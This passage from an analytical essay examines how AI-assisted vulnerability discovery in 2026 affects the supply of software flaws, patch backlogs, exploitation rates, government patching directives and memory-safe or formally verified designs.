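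Economists' models of security spending predict diminishing returns, with each fix costing more than the last. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested this on the Mozilla family of programs, which includes Firefox, and on two web servers, Apache httpd and Tomcat. If returns were diminishing, developers should have been fixing fewer flaws each year. The rate of fixes for httpd had been about constant since 2007, and Tomcat's was rising. Mozilla's fell by 93 percent, but this seems to be mainly because its developers had moved to a code repository that the study did not cover. Neuhaus and Plattner concluded that the supply of easily fixable flaws was not running out.

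### Why the answers differ

The OpenBSD study and the 2012 study counted different things. Ozment and Schechter's main result concerns only flaws that were there at the start, and nobody can add to that group. Neuhaus and Plattner counted fixes for flaws of every age, including those in new code. Ozment and Schechter's own data show how much this matters. The study covers fifteen release periods of about six months each, and the table leaves out the middle one:

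| Flaws reported in OpenBSD | First seven periods | Last seven periods |
|---|---|---|
| Present when the study began | 55 | 29 |
| Introduced later | 18 | 31 |
| All | 73 | 60 |

Reports of old flaws in OpenBSD fell by 47 percent, but reports of all flaws fell by only 18 percent, because a rise in reports of newer flaws offset half the drop. Someone who counted all fixes together might easily have missed the decline in old flaws.

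Rescorla also followed fixed releases, so that method doesn't explain why the OpenBSD study reached a different result. Ozment and Schechter attribute the difference to how the flaws were dated. The database Rescorla used often failed to list old versions that contained a flaw, which made many flaws look younger than they were, whereas OpenBSD's public change history shows when each one entered the code. The OpenBSD result also falls within the range Rescorla's data allowed. If people found 67.6 percent of OpenBSD's old flaws in seven and a half years, finding half of them would take roughly four and a half years, which is slower than the fastest decline in that range. Unlike Rescorla, Ozment and Schechter could rule out the possibility of no decline, at least for one unusually careful project.

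None of the three studies could measure how much people were searching for flaws. The number of reports can stay level while the supply shrinks if more people search each year, and it can fall just because people lose interest. This problem is much worse in 2026 because the amount of searching has changed more than anything else.

### A pool that refills

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes the supply as a pool that people drain while programmers refill it:

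- change in the stock of undiscovered flaws = flaws introduced − flaws discovered − flaws removed in other ways
- flaws discovered = search rate × stock

Flaws also disappear when developers rewrite or drop code. Mozilla's fixes peaked during the life of Firefox 2, and later versions inherited almost none of its code, so users who upgraded lost its remaining flaws, whether or not anyone had found them. New flaws can also come from an updated library or a changed setting, even when developers write no new code of their own.

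Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a program, and flaws are removed only when people find and fix them, at a yearly rate of 10 percent of the stock. The stock settles at 1,000, where discoveries match additions. If AI then makes the search ten times as fast, discoveries jump to 1,000 a year, but they fall as the stock shrinks. Eventually the stock approaches 100, and people are again finding about 100 flaws a year. Someone who looked only at the number of discoveries would see no change from before the surge, although the program now has a tenth as many hidden flaws.

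The surge alone doesn't reveal how many flaws there were. Program B below has ten times the stock of program A, but each of its flaws is ten times as hard to find:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered flaws before the speed-up | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Discoveries per year before | 100 | 100 |
| Rate just after the search becomes ten times as fast | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rate one year later | 431 | 914 |
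| Rate three years later | 145 | 767 |
| Undiscovered flaws in the long run | 100 | 1,000 |

When the search for flaws speeds up, the size of the initial jump in discoveries depends only on how much faster the search became, so in the first weeks nobody could tell a program with an enormous supply of flaws from one whose supply will be mostly gone in three years. The difference appears later in how quickly discoveries fall, provided the search continues at the same strength.

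Faghani's model is theoretical and has been tested only in a simulation with invented values. It concludes that the stock of flaws will never reach zero as long as programmers keep adding new ones, which is hard to dispute. Its assumption that all flaws in a program are equally easy to find is more doubtful.

### Why the last flaws cost the most

In *Fuzzing* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk ran automated testing tools called fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. But finding each additional flaw in the same amount of time requires multiplying the number of machines, so the number needed grows exponentially.

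Random inputs trigger some flaws far more often than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the easiest flaw in a program, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. The tenth flaw then takes about half a million inputs to find, and the twentieth about half a billion. A company that doubles its machines finds only one more flaw in the same time. New discoveries become rare and the program looks clean, but any number of harder flaws may remain.

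The one model that fitted the OpenBSD data has a similar shape. It assumes that the wait for the next flaw grows by a fixed percentage with each flaw found. Over the 87 old flaws, the expected wait grew from 20 days to 42, or a little under 1 percent per flaw. That is much slower growth than in the fuzzing example, perhaps because people who read code can change their approach when they stop finding flaws.

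The exponential growth in effort applies to each search method separately. A flaw that only one random input in a trillion would trigger is hard to find by random testing, but someone reading the code may easily see that a check is missing. A new method changes the order of difficulty among the remaining flaws, and some of the hardest to find become the easiest. In terms of the pool, the search rate for those flaws rises suddenly from close to zero.

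In Firefox, for example, Mythos Preview found at least ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had found two releases before. In the compiled Windows code described earlier, the strongest model was still finding many bugs when Grok had almost stopped finding them.

A company that stops finding new flaws may therefore have found only the ones its current tools can detect. This gives it some protection against attackers who use the same tools or weaker ones, but it knows much less about what next year's model will find.

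### Has the flood of patches peaked?

The Linux kernel is a good place to look for signs that flaws are running out in 2026, because its lead developer, Linus Torvalds, comments on each test version. Each new release begins with a merge window, about two weeks when Torvalds accepts new work. Weekly test versions follow, called release candidates and numbered rc1, rc2 and so on. They should contain mostly fixes and get smaller each week.

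Linux release candidates stayed large in 2026. LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026) quotes Torvalds suspecting that AI tools were behind an unusual number of patches, a pattern that had started with version 7.0. By August, he was calling oversized candidates the "new normal", according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). The merge window for 7.4 then broke the record, with 19,671 changes since 7.3, according to a Phoronix count reported by Slashdot. AI may not be the only reason. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, notes that people expect 7.4 to be the next long-term support release, which gives developers a reason to get their work in.

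The first hint that fixes might be overtaking new reports came on 8 November. In *Linux 7.4-rc2*, Torvalds (2026) passed on a claim by Alexei Starovoitov, the lead developer of bpf, the part of the kernel that runs small sandboxed programs, that fixes there were now coming in faster than new reports. Torvalds thought that most other areas had not reached that point, but that "we _may_ be starting to see the tide starting to turn", and told readers not to hold their breath. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), wrote that the worst may be over "according to Linus Torvalds", which overstates his confidence.

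The remark is also about the backlog of reported flaws, which can shrink either because fewer flaws are left to find or because developers fix them faster. Suppose the developers of program A can fix 300 flaws a year. After the search speeds up, unfixed reports accumulate for a year and a half, until there are about 400. The backlog then starts to shrink because discoveries drop below 300 a year, which is a real sign of depletion. But if the developers of program B find enough help to fix 1,000 flaws a year, they get ahead of the reports almost at once, while nearly all of the program's 10,000 flaws are still undiscovered.

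For bpf, hard work must be at least part of the explanation. Starovoitov's name is on 40 of the changes in that release candidate alone, some of them tests. Elsewhere, the capacity to handle patches may be shrinking. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip company Arm, announced in November that he would stop reviewing patches outside the areas he maintains because so many were AI-generated. He told The Register that such patches had gone from appearing weekly to making up half of what he sees in review.

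The following weeks brought no clear decline. *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4* (González, 2026) reports that Torvalds called the fourth candidate enormous, with small fixes everywhere. The fifth, on 29 November, was still larger than usual for that stage. *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC5 Released* (sk, 2026) reports that many of its fixes were in code that handles errors Torvalds said seldom occur in practice. Perhaps the searchers have used up the more obvious flaws and moved on to obscure ones. It is just as possible that language models are good at spotting this kind of mistake and would have reported it even if more obvious flaws remained.

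Other companies' fix counts were still rising in the autumn. The Register, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and 974 in September, each a record. Oracle fixed 1,449 in one month. If search speed had jumped only once, discoveries should have peaked at the start and then fallen. Microsoft's three records in four months suggest that the search was still speeding up or that the company was working through a backlog. Either way, effort was not yet steady enough for a decline to be meaningful. The 2026 figures show a surge, and telling program A from program B will take at least several more months of data.

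### Flaws that AI adds

In Faghani's model, the long-run stock of hidden flaws is the number introduced per year divided by the search rate, and AI affects both. With a search ten times as fast, program A ends up with 100 hidden flaws instead of 1,000. If AI also helps its programmers write ten times as much code of the same quality, the stock stays at 1,000, and they have 1,000 flaws to fix every year instead of 100. The program would be ten times as large, so its vulnerability density would be much lower, but an attacker would have just as many flaws to look for.

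The best-known tests of AI-written code found high rates of security flaws, but they are weak evidence about today's inflow of new flaws because they predate the models that write code in late 2026. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 tasks that invite well-known security mistakes. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. In 2025 Veracode gave similar tasks to more than 100 language models and found a security flaw in 45 percent of the results. Because these tasks invite mistakes, ordinary code should have a much lower rate. The tests also did not measure how often human programmers fail the same tasks.

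The Linux kernel project asks contributors to label patches they made with machine help, so the AI share could be measured directly, but as of September nobody had published it, according to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. In August, TechRadar reported that AI tools were reviewing the kernel's code but people were still writing the patches. Stoakes's complaint in November suggests that this was changing.

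Developers fixed between 1,500 and 2,000 CVEs in version 7.2 of the kernel. If they fix as many in 7.4, the kernel's stock of flaws would grow only if that version's 19,671 changes introduced more flaws than were fixed. Roughly 8 to 10 percent of the changes would each have to add one. That rate would be extremely high for confirmed, exploitable vulnerabilities, but it is more plausible under the kernel team's much broader standard for a CVE.

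The amount of new code is a poor guide to how many flaws it contains. OpenBSD 2.4 changed 0.42 million lines and brought 14 known vulnerabilities, while version 2.9 changed 2.23 million and brought 4. Renamed files inflate the second line count, but the content of the code also mattered. Version 2.4 added OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, which attract people looking for flaws and do damage when they fail. For the same reason, AI-written code for a login system deserves more worry than the same amount for drawing charts.

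Fixes can introduce flaws too. If one fix in ten adds a new flaw, Program A's long-run stock rises only from 100 to 111, because the fast search also catches most of the new flaws. If every second fix added one, the stock would double to 200, still a fifth of what it was before AI. Faulty fixes would cancel the benefit of searching only if nearly every fix created a new flaw. Neuhaus and Plattner found that developers in their three projects seldom had to fix a fix, but people wrote those patches and colleagues had time to read them. If reviewers like Stoakes cut back while the number of AI-generated patches grows, the error rate could rise.

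AI can also reduce the inflow. A developer who uses a model to check each change before release removes flaws that would otherwise have reached users. If these checks catch half of the new flaws, program A's long-run stock falls from 100 to 50.

### Devices that never receive the fixes

Depleting the supply of flaws helps only those who install the new versions. A router or an industrial controller that never gets an update keeps the same flaws. The maker's search of the current version still affects that device, because old and new versions share much of their code. From each published fix to that shared code, attackers can learn about a flaw that the device will always have.

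By the end of the study, the OpenBSD developers had fixed all 87 of the old flaws reported to that point. A computer still running the first version, without any of the fixes, would have had 87 publicly known vulnerabilities.

A faster search reveals the flaws in devices that are never updated sooner. Suppose a device runs an early copy of program A with 1,000 flaws and never receives an update. At the old search rate, the maker's work on newer versions would reveal about 95 of those flaws in the first year. At ten times the rate, it would reveal about 630 in the first year and 950 within three, while the up-to-date program became much safer. The only remaining term in Faghani's equation that can reduce the device's stock of flaws is removal in other ways, which here means taking the device out of service.

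## What happens after a flaw is found: fixes and attacks

After a flaw is found, people have to check the report, send it to the software's maintainers, and write, test and release a fix. Then every user has to install it. The fix for Heartbleed was released 17 days after the flaw was found, but some popular sites had still not installed it nearly two months later. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but most of the later steps still depend on how fast people work.

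### From a report to an installed fix

Findings first pile up at the checking stage. A reviewer has to reproduce the problem, make sure nobody has already reported it, judge how serious it is and write a clear report. When Anthropic first searched Firefox, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser in the time staff took to confirm and submit one flaw. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, without checking each one. Anthropic sent 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148. Mozilla has a security team to sort such reports, but many open-source projects have only a few volunteers.

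Writing a fix can be quick. The one for Heartbleed only had to add a length check. But developers also have to test whether the change breaks anything else, adapt it to each older version they still support, and schedule a release. Sistany argues that these steps and customers' own upgrade schedules account for most of the time and effort in a repair, so AI-written patches won't clear the backlog of unfixed flaws.

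AI is getting better at writing patches. Sistany cites research systems that produce a plausible patch for more than 80 percent of the flaws in some evaluations. "Plausible" means that the patch stops the known attack and the program still passes its existing tests. The evaluations use flaws that someone has already located and can trigger at will, which are the easiest to repair. Sistany concedes that nobody has published a breakdown of repair costs, so the argument could be wrong if writing the patch is most of the work.

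### Why the backlog keeps growing

Suppose a project receives 10 valid reports a week and can fix 8. Its backlog grows by 2 a week. After a year, 104 flaws are waiting, and a new report at the back of the queue waits 13 weeks. After two years, both numbers have doubled. If an AI scanner doubles the reports to 20 a week from the start, the backlog after one year is 624 and a new report waits a year and a half.

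The backlog grows until reports slow down or the project gets more capacity. Reports may well slow eventually if the supply of flaws is running out, but users are exposed in the meantime.

Even a project that can only just keep up with reports will have a long queue, because reports arrive irregularly and some fixes take much longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, if reports use a share r of the project's capacity, the average number of unfinished reports is r / (1 − r). That average is 4 at 80 percent of capacity and 19 at 95 percent. It grows without limit as r approaches 100 percent, and above 100 percent the queue keeps growing over time.

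Sorting reports by severity helps. If 3 of the 10 weekly reports are serious and the project always fixes those first, they hardly wait, and the growing backlog consists entirely of minor flaws. This depends on accurate severity ratings, which are a weak point of AI reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

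Speeding up one step does little if a later step is the slowest. If outside firms check 20 reports a week for a project that can fix only 8, raising that to 40 gets no more flaws fixed and moves more of the backlog from the firms to the maintainers. Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and intends its direct scanning service for projects that can keep up with confirmed serious reports.

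The flaws still waiting to be fixed may also be more dangerous than average. Sistany argues that teams tend to make the easy repairs first, which leaves the flaws that are harder to fix. Many of those are design mistakes, such as one service trusting another when it shouldn't, and an attacker can do a lot with them. One exception is a memory error in code that reads files from untrusted sources, which is usually easy to fix but very valuable to an attacker.

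A long backlog of unfixed flaws is worth stealing because somebody has already found, confirmed and rated them. An attacker who copied it could skip the work of finding them.

### How many of Anthropic's findings have been fixed

Anthropic publishes enough figures to follow its findings through most of these steps. Anthropic's totals on 2 November were:

| Step reached | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
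| An outside firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Some rows include flaws that the row above doesn't, because Anthropic sent many of the reports without an outside check and some maintainers fixed a flaw without replying.

A much smaller count of fixes has received more publicity. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number of entries marked as fixed in its public ledger rose by 15, from 202 to 217. That is almost 800 new findings for every fix. Patrick Garrity, who did the count, called the numbers damning.

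The figure of 15 leaves out most of the fixes. Anthropic's total of patched findings rose by 208, from 421 in Garrity's September post to 629 in November. Garrity had noticed in September that the two counts disagreed, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. The ledger may also be behind because most details appear in it late.

Both counts miss some fixes. Maintainers sometimes release a fix without an advisory, and Anthropic can count only the fixes it knows about. Anthropic also counts a patch only if it came after the report, according to its glossary. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Repairs that Glasswing partners make to their own products, such as Mozilla's 271 in Firefox 150, are separate from both counts.

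The 11,813 is also the wrong number to compare with fixes, because it counts unchecked candidates, most of which no maintainer had seen. It is fairer to compare fixes with reports. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or 12 percent, and many of those reports were only weeks old. But counting 208 fixes instead of 15 still leaves 57 candidates from Anthropic's models for each fix, so Garrity is right that discovery is far ahead of repair.

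Delays also mean that some flaws reach their disclosure deadline before they are fixed. In July, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) noted that more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy without being published. Publishing an unfixed flaw tells attackers about it, but keeping it secret leaves users unaware of it while others may discover it. The 18 flaws that were patched early suggest that other people do find some of the same ones.

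### The load in 2026

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by the afternoon of 13 November 2026. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts were at least double the 2025 total with six weeks of the year left. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

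Microsoft's monthly updates grew even faster. Before June 2026, they contained about 100 fixes each, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post for Cisco's security research unit, Talos. The number reached a record 622 in July, a new record of 975 in September, and 1,415 in October.

In October, critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, set off what CNBC called a global security scramble. In mid-November, researchers found a serious flaw in Java, which about 90 percent of the 500 largest US companies use. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists both cases, along with some 25 names that people have coined for the flood of flaws. It also reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws that Mythos had found.

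In the week of the Java flaw, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. The *Wall Street Journal* linked them to hurried patching. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't establish what caused each outage. Even if patches are as reliable as before, installing more of them should cause more outages. If each update has a 1 percent chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installs 100 a year has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. With 200 updates, the chance is 87 percent.

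That risk is the usual reason for testing an update before installing it everywhere. An administrator who tests less is protected sooner but will have more outages.

### How long installation takes

The best recent figures on installing fixes come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which Sistany summarises. They cover flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which organisations have the strongest reason to fix. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of flaws they did not fix at all rose from 12 to 16 percent.

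These organisations closed flaws as quickly as before but reached a smaller share of them. Qualys, a security company that contributed data to Verizon, found that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, counting only the instances that teams closed. Meanwhile, the number of instances of listed flaws grew by 78 percent, from 296 million to 527 million. The smaller share is consistent with the queue arithmetic, which predicts this result when the number of incoming flaws grows faster than teams' capacity to fix them.

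The delay also affects organisations with mature security. At every level of maturity, between 60 and 70 percent of the listed flaws were still open after a week. All of this was in 2025, before AI tools began reporting flaws in large numbers.

### How a fix helps attackers

Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw it repaired, and tools like the AI framework Google found in November could make that faster.

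A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software shows how little time users may have before attacks begin. Hacktron, an AI agent working for defenders, found the flaw, and the details became public in February 2026. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, one group was exploiting it within four days and five more within seven. The groups stole data and installed malicious programs. An organisation that took the 43-day median to install the fix would have been exposed for more than a month after the first attacks.

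VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, which is broader than CISA's. It recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Its data show how long after publication the first evidence of an attack appeared:

| First evidence of an attack | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
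| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

In half of 2026, attackers first attacked almost as many flaws in the month after publication as they had in all of 2025, so the rate nearly doubled. The rate of first attacks on or before publication fell slightly. This is consistent with attackers learning more from published fixes and advisories, though the table can't show how they learned of any particular flaw.

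The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers may have become faster, but the median can also fall even if their speed hasn't changed. When far more flaws are published, new flaws make up a larger share of those available to attackers, so the flaws they exploit will tend to be newer.

The security company Rapid7 reports much shorter times for July to September. It found that 71 percent of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*) and that the average for high-severity flaws was three days (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). These times probably differ from VulnCheck's because the two companies count different flaws. VulnCheck includes many old flaws that attackers were first seen using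 years later, which raises its median.

### What governments now ask

In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". They have to prepare before the updates arrive, because an organisation that can install ten a week can do little when it receives a hundred. It can prepare by adding staff, automating updates, or removing software it doesn't need.

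The US government has gone further for its own civilian agencies. On 10 June, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced fixed deadlines with a ranking by risk. As Sistany explains, agencies ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
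- How much control would the attacker gain?

A flaw that meets every criterion has to be fixed within three days. Others get longer, and those in the lowest tier have no fixed date and can wait until the system's next scheduled upgrade. Disconnecting a system from the internet lowers the priority of its flaws, and new evidence of attacks raises it. For some high-risk flaws, CISA now also uses its list to tell agencies to check whether someone has already broken in (Rosendahl, 2026, *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*). This check matters because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who got in before it was applied.

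Three days is a demanding deadline when the median time for a full fix is 43 days. The directive makes the deadline feasible by applying it to few flaws and letting many others wait, which Sistany thinks is right when capacity is fixed. But Sistany points out that the criteria are public, so attackers can work out where unfixed flaws will remain. A deep design flaw in a system without an internet connection gets the lowest priority, even though Stuxnet showed that a determined attacker can reach such systems.

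CISA's list is also incomplete. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 flaws on them. CISA's list included 12 of the 61. An agency that relied on the list would not have known that the three-day limit might apply to the other 49.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to report actively exploited flaws, with a first warning within 24 hours. The duty to fix flaws starts only in December 2027. A maker that finds a flaw itself and decides to leave it in the product doesn't have to report it under the act until someone exploits it. One reason for this gap, according to Sistany, is that regulators can observe an attack but not what a company's engineers know. If makers had to report every flaw they knew about, some might stop looking for flaws.

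### What attackers use

Attackers often target kinds of software that AI laboratories talk about less. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, the programs people use to run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Attackers also frequently targeted network devices such as routers and firewalls. Both are easy to reach from the internet, and the plugins often come from small developers whose code never had much expert attention.

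Part of the long-term rise in exploited flaws comes from changes in how they are counted. VulnCheck attributes much of the increase since 2024 to security companies that began assigning CVEs to flaws in WordPress plugins on a large scale. Attackers may have exploited just as many flaws before without anyone listing them.

AI software is a newer target. VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI products. Attackers used flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to steal passwords and keys, probably for paid AI services, and to install programs that mine cryptocurrency. Such tools attract attackers because they often run code by design and hold the keys to other systems.

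### Whether the danger is overstated

The number of exploited flaws has grown much more slowly than the number of published ones. Three analyses agree on this, although they count differently:

| Analysis | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | Monthly total doubled during the period | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |
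| Talos, 2026 to the end of September compared with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |

VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell to 1.4 percent, from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. When Talos wrote about Microsoft's September release, attackers had exploited three of its 975 flaws. In October the figure was one of 1,415 (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Rosendahl, writing for Talos, concludes that there is no "zero-day apocalypse" yet. VulnCheck calls the impact of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest" and considers it overhyped.

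The number of exploited flaws can rise even as the share of published flaws that attackers exploit falls. If the number of published flaws doubles and the share exploited falls by a quarter, the number exploited rises by half. Google's figures amount to 17.6 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up two-thirds from 10.6 in 2025. CISA's list grew by 324 flaws up to 27 November, 45 percent more than the year before, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

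*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, Google's analysis by Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee, also reports that the number of exploited flaws Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, which accounts for less than half of the overall increase. Most of the rest must be flaws that the software's maker had already disclosed, where installing fixes sooner could have helped. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

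#### Are flaws found by AI more dangerous?

VulnCheck collected 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3 percent. This is close to the 1.4 percent exploitation rate for all flaws, so VulnCheck sees no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 1.4 percent includes attacks on old flaws. At 1.4 percent, the 495 newly exploited flaws imply that about 35,000 CVEs were published in the same six months. Only 191 of the 495 were exploited within a month of publication, and 347 within a year, so the rate for recent flaws was between 0.5 and 1 percent. Most AI-found flaws are recent, so their rate of 1.3 percent looks a little high. But with only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent, so the data don't show whether AI-found flaws are exploited more often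 than other recent flaws.

*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws Google judged likely to have been found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google rated only 39 percent of the likely AI-found flaws as low-risk, compared with 69 percent of the others. Google thinks the main reason is that researchers point AI agents at the most sensitive code, so the figures reflect how people use AI as much as what AI is good at.

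Attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck linked to Anthropic. That low count is also partly a success for defenders, who found the flaws first, and most of the flaws have a fix. The count is very weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker had the same model and kept the findings secret.

#### What the exploitation counts leave out

Evidence of attacks often arrives late. Thirty percent of the flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year. Most of the flaws Microsoft disclosed in September and October were only weeks old when Talos counted the attacks on them, so those counts will probably grow. The big rise in published flaws began around the middle of 2026, and much of the evidence about their exploitation won't exist until 2027. VulnCheck says it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up.

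Other attacks go undetected and are never counted. Operation Triangulation ran for about four years before Kaspersky noticed it, and the flaws it exploited were missing from every list during that time. An attacker whose AI system finds new flaws would have good reason to use those flaws sparingly. AI appeared in only 8 percent of the incidents that Rapid7 tracked, perhaps because attackers rarely use it or because investigators rarely see traces of it.

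The large increase in disclosed flaws has not so far brought an equal increase in attacks, despite claims that it would. But the number of exploited flaws is rising while organisations fix a smaller share of them, so the risk to a typical organisation has probably grown.

Attackers also don't need many flaws. In late 2025, nearly 40 percent of the incidents Cisco Talos investigated involved attacks on internet-facing software. The quarter before, the share was over 60 percent because of a surge in attacks using ToolShell, a single exploit chain against Microsoft's SharePoint servers.

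## Designs that remove flaws or limit what they allow

Patching removes only known flaws. Designers who expect others to remain can use tools that rule out whole classes of mistakes, or structure the system so that an attacker gains little from a flaw nobody else knows about.

### Memory-safe languages

In C and C++, a program can read or write any memory address it calculates, and the programmer has to make sure the address is right. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust automatically check that each access stays within the data it belongs to and prevent a program from using memory it has already freed. Rust catches many of these mistakes before the program runs, which makes it fast enough for operating systems.

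In Rust, trying to copy 10,000 bytes out of a 24-byte heartbeat message would have caused an error. Heartbleed could still have occurred if the programmer had kept reusing one large block of memory with old data in it, because memory safety doesn't prevent that kind of logic mistake.

The best-documented test is Android, where Google left much of the old C and C++ in place and wrote more and more new code in memory-safe languages. Google (2024) explains that most flaws are in new or recently changed code, and that those in older code decline roughly exponentially. If half of them disappeared every two years, an eighth would be left after six. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell below 20 percent for the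 first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of 70 percent.

The exponential decline is based on flaws people found with the methods of the time. AI tools have since found many flaws more than ten years old, so Android's remaining C and C++ code may contain more flaws than expected from the curve.

Vander Stoep also compares how many memory-safety vulnerabilities Android's code has per million lines. Google has found one potential vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The comparison is somewhat biased towards Rust, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to search it. One flaw is also a very small sample. If flaws are found at random, a count of one is compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. Even that would be roughly 900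 times lower than the C and C++ figure, so Rust's advantage is almost certainly large.

Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which an operating system needs for tasks such as controlling hardware. About 4 percent of Android's Rust is in such sections. If those 200,000 lines were as flawed as C, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities. Google has reported one, which was in unsafe code in a library that reads images, and fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway, because it places zones the program cannot access around large blocks of memory. Exploit mitigations are therefore still useful in a mostly safe program.

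The switch to Rust seems to have caused Google little difficulty. Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and Google has to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. These figures cover new code by Google's engineers and don't measure the cost of rewriting a large old program.

More than 80 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety flaws, and Rust would not necessarily have prevented them, since a programmer can forget a permission check in any language. The second stage of FORCEDENTRY didn't depend on a memory error, and neither did the faulty token check that let Storm-0558 into government mailboxes.

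### What the seL4 proof guarantees

Formal verification can rule out more kinds of mistakes. Developers write a specification, a mathematical description of what a program may do, and then prove that the code never does anything else. Another program checks every step of the proof. The proof covers all the inputs its assumptions allow, not just the ones somebody tested.

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the smallest possible core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart and controls how they communicate, while drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. The proof has several layers:

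1. An abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel may do.
2. A more detailed model describes how the kernel does it, and a proof shows that the model allows nothing the abstract specification forbids.
3. Another proof shows the same for the C code in relation to the model.
4. On some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the machine code matches the C, so a mistake by the compiler (the program that translates C into machine code) can't invalidate the result.

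The proved code can't contain a buffer overflow, because that would violate the specification. seL4's overview of its proofs also lists null pointer errors and memory leaks as excluded. Further proofs show that the specification keeps programs apart, so one can't change another's data or obtain its secrets without permission. According to the programme of the seL4 Summit 2026, the developers extended these security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors that year.

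Verifying the kernel took a lot of work for a small program. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C, the proof at roughly 200,000 lines, and the original effort at about 20 person-years. That is 435 lines of C per person-year. At the same rate, verifying a browser of 30 million lines would take about 69,000 person-years.

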